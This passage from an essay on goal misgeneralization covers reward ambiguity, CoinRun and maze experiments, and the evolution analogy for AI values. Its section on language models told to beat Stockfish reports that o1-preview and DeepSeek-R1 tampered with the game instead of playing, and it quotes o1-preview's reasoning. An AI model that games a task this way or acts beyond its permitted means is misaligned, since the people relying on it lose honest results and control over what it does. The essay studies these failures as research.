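Even an observer who knows the policy π completely cannot work out which planner p and reward function R produced it without further assumptions. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π, so every reward function fits every policy. A chess champion could therefore be trying to win, to lose or to arrange the pieces in a particular pattern, depending on how the planner works.

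The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by description length, and they show that this doesn't solve the problem. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

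Suppose a chess player has two possible moves. One wins 80% of the time, the other wins 30% of the time, and there are no draws. A player who values a win at +1 and a loss at −1 gets an average of 0.6 from the first move and −0.4 from the second. It picks the move with the higher average, which is the first. Another player wants to lose, and values a loss at +1 and a win at −1. Its averages are −0.6 and 0.4, but it plans so badly that it always picks the move with the lower average, so it plays the first move too. The two players make the same moves in every position, even though one is trying to win and the other is trying to lose.

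Other silly explanations are just as short. One is that the player has no preferences and its planner always produces its policy π. Another is that its only preference is to do exactly what it does. Every explanation of π has to contain enough information to produce π, and these two contain hardly anything more.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a sensible account of a person's values is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify many biases. Simplicity is a better guide for perfect play in Go, because the short description of that play, an exhaustive search for a win, is already a sensible explanation. But simplicity still gives no reason to prefer this explanation to its reverse, in which the program wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for that goal.

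Watching the player in more situations doesn't help either, because the reversed player would make the same choice in each. The observer has to assume some competence, for example that someone who nearly always wins is probably not trying to lose. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of assumption normative and say that observation alone can't supply it.

Reading the code would not settle which description is right. A version of AlphaZero that scored a win as −1 and searched for the lowest score would play identically, but nobody would say that it wanted to lose. For a chess program, the two descriptions are arguably equivalent. The difference matters more for people, because helping someone requires knowing which outcome to help with.

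Assuming that the program is competent reduces the ambiguity about its aim but doesn't remove it. The four aims in the table all lead to skilful play and would lead to different behaviour only outside legal games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity: two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. One of its examples is a system trained to predict whether code is correct. Two goals could lead to identical predictions on the training code but different ones on code written to mislead. The paper proves that training under such ambiguity can produce a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

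According to the behavioral selection model, several motivations can likewise fit the same rewarded behaviour. If they all earn the same reward, which one a trained system ends up with depends on other features of the training, such as the random starting weights and the patterns the network learns most easily. Unlike the puzzle about reversed signs, this ambiguity can sometimes be resolved by testing the system in a situation where the motivations lead to different actions.

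### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran such an experiment with the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 different levels, the programs reliably reached the coin.

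The researchers then put the coin in random places. The programs still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The objective was as simple as a win condition and entirely correct, since the programs got points only for the coin, but they learned to run to the end of the level because that had always led to the coin before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how an AI can draw the wrong general lesson from its training.

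A program that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate alone doesn't show whether it learned to seek the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their program on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right, at random. The small difference may reflect the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained program jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

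Armstrong and colleagues then let a program study images from the new levels without any rewards. Their method produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the program got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The person's choice added only one bit of information, which the original training levels didn't contain. The method is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how well it would work elsewhere.

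Langosco and colleagues also separately examined the policy network and the value network they had trained together. The value network predicted high rewards near the wall at the end of the level, with no noticeable difference when a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall passable. The value network's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the policy network continued right and went through it in all 114 cases. The value network had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, and the policy network to move right, so it is not obvious which should count as the program's goal. AlphaZero's search uses the corresponding networks together, so a similar mismatch could be harder to notice there.

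A program that misses the coin might be incompetent, or it might be pursuing a different goal. To tell these failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two explanations fit a path through a grid. Either the program is heading for some square, or it follows fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. For a path that led to the target's old location, they calculated a 99.99% probability that the program was heading for some square. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 6.7%. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

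*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition inspired by Dennett. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire to achieve it, and its behaviour may be consistent with several goals at once. In this sense, the CoinRun programs had the goal of reaching the end of the level.

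Shah and colleagues describe a program that apparently learned to follow its companion rather than to do whatever brought rewards. In a simulated 3D world, the program received rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, it had an expert companion that always knew the order, and it learned to follow the companion. The researchers then replaced the expert with a companion that always went the wrong way. The program kept following and collected one penalty after another, although its input included the rewards and penalties it had received.

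### Training that separates the goals

If the training situations don't distinguish between two goals, an obvious remedy is to add some that do. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun programs went for the coin much more often if just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that 2% isn't always enough. In one test, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In a similar test, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. A third test, in which the mouse collected keys and opened chests, again required about 10%.

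Rare exceptions may have little effect. Suppose the best possible score in any maze is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce such a mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training that concentrates on failures. A second program looks for mazes in which the mouse does much worse than it could, and gives it more of them, so a mouse that ignores the cheese gets more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In theory, an ideal version of this method prevents the problem completely. In the experiments, the method usually did better than standard training, and the best version worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But that version had to know the best possible score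 in every maze. In the test with keys and chests, one version that estimated the best score did worse than standard training. The method also needs the right reward in the unusual mazes, which is easy to arrange when the goal is reaching cheese.

Training on wins and losses in chess can distinguish winning from capturing pieces, because a program meets many positions over millions of games in which taking a piece loses. But winning by legal moves and having the record show a win never differ in the training games, so training can't tell them apart. Step 6 is therefore more plausible as a claim about which outcomes on the board AlphaZero favours than about what it would do beyond the board.

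Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what programs do when the objective leaves the choice open. They trained 108 programs to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve were trained on a single object, and the other 96 were trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then put each program in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running it 100 times on each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

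The programs chose between objects fairly consistently, even though training had not rewarded any particular choice. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating. In 89.73% of the pairs they had held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object a program would choose more often. Shape usually affected the programs' choices more than colour did, and the programs still favoured features of their first object after training on the second.

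Brown and Young could partly predict these preferences from the training. They built a simple model of how the value of each colour and shape changes as a program learns. After fitting it only to programs trained on one object, they could predict the choices of those trained on two. They used one kind of network and trained each program only once, so the details may not hold elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in another maze, where a program trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

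These results count partly against *Chess bots do not have goals*. The post is right that the reward doesn't determine how preferences extend to new situations, but other parts of the training can extend them in a fairly orderly way. The results also count against step 6, because the resulting preferences need not match the objective. However, all of these programs could act on their preferences in the new situations because they needed only movements they had already learned. A chess engine that gained access to a file or a power switch, by contrast, would have no trained skill in using it.

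### Language models told to beat a chess engine

Language models can do much more than make legal moves. In February 2025 TIME reported on a study by Palisade Research, a group that investigates risky behaviour in AI. The researchers told seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them, and ran hundreds of trials with each. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of just playing it.

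OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek-R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models did not try without hints from the researchers, and two of OpenAI's newer models, o1 and o3-mini, did not cheat at all. The rates are approximate because developers can change their models without telling anyone. Earlier tests of o1-preview had found more cheating, and DeepSeek-R1 was so popular at the time that the researchers had to give it less time to think.

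In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This ambiguity between winning by legal moves and winning by other means never arose in AlphaZero's training. The models all had the same task but resolved the ambiguity differently, so the task's wording can't explain the difference. TIME suggests that OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards between models, but nobody outside the company knew whether it had blocked this kind of cheating or reduced deceptive behaviour more generally. Gray Swan's tracker shows that newer models still differ widely in how often they cheat.

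The study is weak evidence about AlphaZero. The language models were instructed to win, whereas AlphaZero was only rewarded for winning. They had also learned from human writing, which is full of people who cheat, break into computers and look for loopholes. Some were then trained heavily to solve problems by trial and error, which Palisade's director thinks makes models relentless. Their behaviour could come from any of these sources, none of which is a reward for winning at chess. AlphaZero had no human writing to learn from and no way to tamper with a game, so the fact that it never cheated doesn't show that it would have played fair if it had been able to cheat.

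## Natural selection and human values compared with board games

People who reject step 6, the claim that training on an objective gives a system that objective as its own goal, usually cite humans as a counterexample. According to MIRI, natural selection had a very simple target, inclusive fitness, but people ended up with goals that are far more complicated and only loosely connected to it. Sweet and fatty food once helped people's ancestors survive, and people still like the taste even though much of this food is now bad for them. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks that both tend to find simple workable solutions first and then build on them.

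Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Sex feels good whether or not it can lead to a child, and people have no instinctive disgust at condoms. Before the twentieth century, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness. A creature that cared only about fitness would eat because it knew it needed food to have descendants, and would give up sweets as soon as they got in the way. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle, but that natural selection can't redesign a whole brain at once. For millions of years, animals learned from rewards such as the taste of food. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, they reasoned about how to get more of these rewards. This took a much smaller change than replacing all the rewards with one aim. As a result, humans have many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a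 thousand shards of desire", instead of a single desire for fitness.

The example was still in use in 2026, when *Deep Learning for Physicists* cited it to explain mesa-optimisers. These are trained models that carry out their own optimisation, possibly for a different objective from the one used to train them.

The human case shows that selection by a criterion doesn't always produce something that pursues the criterion. AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, and it plays to win. This doesn't conflict with the human case, because neither case establishes a general rule. AlphaZero shows at most that selection sometimes produces something that pursues the criterion, and it may not show even that, because programmers wrote part of the aim into its search. Several differences between evolution and game training help explain why AlphaZero pursues its criterion and people don't.

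### Why people and AlphaZero turned out differently

AlphaZero can check its criterion while choosing a move, because the rules code returns the true result whenever a line in its search ends in checkmate. An animal can't look up how many descendants a meal will lead to. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how eating sugary food in autumn builds up fat, which helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal can't work out these steps, but it can taste that an apple is sweet.

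The contrast is smaller in the opening of a chess game, where AlphaZero can't search to the end either. It relies on its value network, which, like the sweetness of the apple, gives an immediate signal that went along with success in the past. But training corrected the value network using the results of millions of finished games, whereas a person's sense of taste isn't corrected based on how many grandchildren they have.

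A system can also pursue a criterion only if it can represent it. The position on a chessboard contains nearly everything that determines who has won, and AlphaZero's network has an output that predicts the result. Inclusive fitness involves relatedness and later generations, and biologists did not formulate it until 1964. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that no genome could specify an adult who would want something so abstract in every environment. On this view, evolution's failure to produce such adults is very weak evidence about AI, because AI training adjusts the "brain" directly.

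That explanation is incomplete, because closer approximations to fitness were available. People's ancestors could count grandchildren, and someone who wanted only to have as many as possible might well have had more than someone who also cared about comfort and curiosity. Learning about fitness as an adult doesn't seem to change much either. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI note that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people who understood fitness wanted to maximise it, they would pay to donate.

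Another difference is that AlphaZero played its chess matches under the same rules it trained with. Its opponents changed as it learned, but a win always earned the same reward. Human surroundings have changed much more. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes taste buds as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, whereas people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate and advertisements. The CoinRun programs failed in a similar way when researchers moved the coin. AlphaZero never faced such a test, but if someone changed the rules so that the first player to lose every piece won, its value network would keep giving higher scores to the side with more pieces until further training corrected it.

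Evolution involves two levels of learning. Natural selection slowly changes what animals find rewarding, and each animal learns quickly from those rewards during its life. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one that selection makes to the species, assuming two brain updates per second and a 20-year generation. AlphaZero has only one level of learning, and its weights don't change after training.

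Pope concludes that the usual comparison between ancestral and modern people is mistaken. The CoinRun programs had finished learning when the coin moved, but a child growing up today learns from modern experiences from the start. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two separate training runs than like one trained system in two environments. This argument works well for habits and acquired tastes, but less well for inherited traits such as the liking for sugar, which came from ancestral conditions and still shapes what modern children learn.

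Computer scientists have studied the two-level arrangement as the "optimal reward problem", which Singh and others posed in 2010. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a version in which an outer process adjusts a learner's reward over many lifetimes so that the learner does well by a separate criterion. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that a learner with limited reasoning may do badly at a task when optimising the task's own reward, and may do better with a different one. A fox rewarded only for having cubs would have a handful of rewards in its life to learn from, while a fox rewarded for eating would have thousands. Even a perfect designer might therefore give foxes an appetite instead of a desire for descendants, so the gap between human drives and fitness isn't necessarily a defect.

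### Whether fitness was the objective

One objection to the human case is that natural selection never optimised anybody for fitness, because fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. For example, if soot hides dark moths from birds, dark moths might leave four surviving offspring each and light ones three. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths would then make up 88% of the population after seven generations. If a collector had bred the moths and got the same numbers, people would say the collector was selecting for darkness, and the fitness figures would only record the effect. In the wild, light moths became common again when the air got cleaner, so selection did not even favour one colour permanently.

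On this view, selection favoured a long and changing list of traits, including desires for food, sex, children and status, and people still have these desires. Contraception is a poor counterexample because parents have always weighed children against other things. Foragers, for whom a small child is a heavy burden, kept their families small long before modern contraceptives existed.

Defenders of the human case reply that dark moths spread in dirty air and light moths in clean air for the same reason: birds ate fewer of them before they could breed. Reproductive success explains both changes, so it has a better claim to be the target than any colour does. Their argument also works if humans have acquired no new drives, as long as old drives that used to lead to more descendants now often don't.

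The objection also creates a problem for anyone who compares evolution with games. One could equally say that training selected AlphaZero for protecting its king and advancing its pawns at the right time, and then AlphaZero would match its objective almost by definition. And if the objective of natural selection was a long list of traits, evolution is no longer an example of a short criterion producing rich results. Evolution can illustrate what short objectives do only if its objective is fitness, and people don't pursue fitness.

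It isn't obvious what a creature designed to maximise fitness would do. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a population of identical agents that each choose between two actions. In 80% of generations, only agents that took the first action reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that took the second do. An agent has the best chance of reproducing if it always takes the first action, but a population in which every agent does this dies out in the first generation where reproducing requires the second.

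If a share p of the agents take the first action and each success leaves two copies, the population's long-run growth per generation is

2 × p<sup>0.8</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>0.2</sup>

The population grows fastest when p is 0.8, at about 21% per generation. Each agent then has only a 68% chance of reproducing. When p is 0.99, that chance rises to 79.4%, but the population shrinks by about 21% per generation. Selection over many generations therefore works against agents that maximise their own expected offspring. This result depends on every agent facing the same conditions at the same time, as in a drought, and Brennan and colleagues note that the best split can change otherwise. They also cite economics research that similarly concludes that natural selection need not favour preferences for maximising expected fitness, especially when a whole population shares the same risks or individuals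 have limited information.

### Whether humans score well anyway

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), accepts that evolution has something like an objective but argues that humans are a success by its standard. Cannell measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, whether or not individuals think about fitness. By this measure, humanity's score is more than 10,000 times that of a typical species of great ape. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, there should be ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out this way, and nobody has found any.

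A critic replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not species with large populations. A gene could give its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers but lower everybody's number of offspring as it spreads. With invented numbers, the average could fall from 1.2 surviving offspring per parent when nobody has the gene to 0.88 when everybody does. The gene takes over because its carriers keep their advantage throughout, and the population then shrinks by 12% per generation. Most people do far less than they could to make their genes relatively more common, since few take every opportunity to donate to sperm or egg banks.

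Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that ruins its population may disappear along with it. The critic thought this kind of selection was much weaker than selection within a population. Another participant pointed out that groups with low birth rates will shrink and others will replace them, so selection may eventually correct the mismatch. But that would take many generations, and technology changes faster.

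This dispute matters less for step 6 than it might seem to, because a system can get a high score without wanting one. The sheet of paper with a perfect tic-tac-toe policy gets the best possible score. Cannell's evidence that humans have so far not done badly at natural selection's objective counts against the stronger claim that a system must do badly at an objective it doesn't share.

The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares predicts that the gap will grow. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They expect most parents would eventually want it if it were safe and cheap, which suggests that parents care about their children and not about their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection concerns inherited traits, whatever carries them. Animals don't fill their cells with spare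 copies of their DNA, although these would take few resources, because extra molecules don't help to spread the trait. So if the treated children could pass on their traits through the new machinery, they might not be a failure by evolution's standard. Cannell objects that such scenarios haven't happened and therefore aren't evidence.

### Sparse and dense feedback

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a fictional dialogue between Doomimir, who thinks that current methods of building AI will end in disaster, and Simplicia, who doesn't. Doomimir cites human evolution as proof that a system need not want what it was trained for. Simplicia agrees that nobody should expect a perfect match, but thinks that how close it gets depends on the objective and the training method. Evolution gave very sparse feedback, affecting only which genes became more common, so human motives depended on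 many accidents of the ancestral environment. AI developers can give dense feedback, with billions of examples of the right output, which leaves much less room for surprises.

Simplicia also points out that people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir replies with cases where breeding went wrong. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects began to eat larvae instead of limiting how much they bred. Simplicia thinks such results would surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what the selection rewards.

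Sparse feedback alone probably doesn't explain why humans don't pursue fitness. AlphaZero's reward is also very sparse, since each game ends in one of three results, which carry at most about 1.6 bits of information. Yet its play on the board tracks winning fairly well. Its training turns the sparse reward into feedback on every position and move, which is possible because it has exact rules and can play millions of games. Brains also turn a sparse criterion into frequent signals, such as hunger and pleasure, but these signals stayed much the same when their link to reproduction weakened.

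Doomimir replies that even with dense feedback, a system can behave well on every training example and still behave badly elsewhere. By evolution's standard, ancestral humans would have seemed to be doing well. Simplicia answers that aliens who studied those humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees, but thinks competent aliens could also predict that today's language models will come to care about things for which people have no words. Brown and Young's maze experiments give Simplicia a little support, because the researchers could partly predict their programs' preferences from the training, but those programs were far simpler than a language model.

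### Why people have many drives

*Thou Art Godshatter* mostly attributes the number of human drives to the clumsiness of natural selection. A different explanation is that many simple drives take less computation than pursuing one goal. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes the corresponding argument about neural networks, which are usually trained by gradient descent, a method that makes many small adjustments to the weights. Other researchers had argued that gradient descent would tend to produce systems that search for ways to achieve a simple goal, because a search procedure and a goal can be described much more briefly than what to do in every situation. Go is an extreme example, since a short program would play it perfectly by exhaustive search.

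Vendrov replies that training doesn't select for short programs. Programmers like them because they are easy to write and check, and a programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's. A neural network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory, and training optimizes for the best approximate answers within those limits. The capacity a network uses to compare options can't also be used to make a better first guess, so a collection of rules of thumb may do better than a search.

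Vendrov's example of a very short but terrible program sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. With ten different items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, whereas an ordinary method needs a few dozen comparisons.

Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that good general problem-solving, including by humans, relies much more on breaking a problem into parts and on methods that work for many problems than on such evaluation, so it need not take so much computation. Vendrov accepts that training might favour search in tasks such as random mazes, where rules of thumb don't help.

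Leela's policy network is evidence for both sides. It looks several moves ahead, but a rule of thumb favouring safe moves sometimes overrides the winning line it has apparently found.

Vendrov's argument applies fairly naturally to animals. An animal with ten options each day has 10<sup>365</sup> ways to spend a year, and it can't compare their effects on its fitness. Hunger and fear let it make a workable choice immediately. Natural selection would therefore favor many drives that require little calculation over a single goal that requires a lot, even if it could produce either.

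As Vendrov points out, however, evolution does favour short descriptions to some extent, because everything an animal inherits genetically has to fit in its genome. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to list the connections in a brain. Given this limit, the original argument would predict a compact search with a simple goal. One plausible compromise is a genome that specifies a way of learning and a set of bodily rewards, and leaves the rest to experience. This would fit people's ability to plan years ahead while having many different aims, but nobody has shown that these pressures produced those traits.

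### Whether friendship is a strategy

The commenter who brought up Go in the 2010 exchange was right that complicated behaviour doesn't prove complicated values. Someone who watched AlphaZero without knowing the rules of chess might conclude that it liked castling, connected pawns and rooks on open files, when these are all strategies for winning, an aim that can be stated in one line. Similarly, the variety of human life is not in itself evidence for the complexity-of-value thesis.

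But it doesn't follow that human values are simple. The thesis concerns terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. A chess player who wants connected pawns only as a means to winning will give them up as soon as they get in the way of winning. We can't learn from chess whether human preferences behave like this.

Friendship is a good test because it is on Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake and also has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Friends share food, protect one another and help with children. If friendship were only a strategy for reproduction, people should lose interest in it when it can no longer affect their inclusive fitness. A widow of 80 with no living relatives can no longer affect hers, but she usually keeps her friends, and they may matter to her more than ever. One participant in the discussion of *Some humans are fitness maximizers*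 made a similar point about parents. Love for one's children may have evolved because it increased fitness, but fitness isn't the parents' own reason for loving them.

The widow can know all about the evolution of friendship and still make plans to see her friends. She may be acting out of habit, like a policy network that keeps outputting moves after the rules have changed, but people usually drop a habit once they notice that it is pointless.

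In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares uses a thought experiment to test another value. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with mechanical reasoning that does more for your fitness, and to adjust you so that you stay just as attractive to potential mates. A person who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. The equivalent offer for friendship would remove the affection and keep all the practical benefits. Most people would presumably refuse that too, but their answers are weaker evidence than the widow's behaviour. A person known to be willing to give up affection for an advantage would make an unattractive friend, so refusing could itself be a good strategy.

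These tests show that reproduction isn't the aim behind friendship, but they don't prove that friendship is a terminal value. People might want friends only for the pleasure of their company, and if everything on Frankena's list were a means to pleasure, the thesis would be false. One could test this by asking people whether they would accept imitation friends who were just as enjoyable, if they would never find out the friends were fake. Anyone who refused would seem to want something besides pleasure. Each item on the list needs a similar test, and the thesis depends on how many turn out to be terminal values and whether a short principle covers them.

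The shortness of the fitness criterion doesn't show that human values are simple. Almost all the information in AlphaZero's play comes from the rules, the training code and a seed. Natural selection, however, took place in a world with particular climates, foods, predators and accidents, and human drives reflect some of them. For example, a liking for sweetness is useful only where sugar is scarce and nourishing food contains it. On another planet, the same criterion could have led to quite different values. Soares can therefore consistently hold that human values are much more complex than inclusive fitness.
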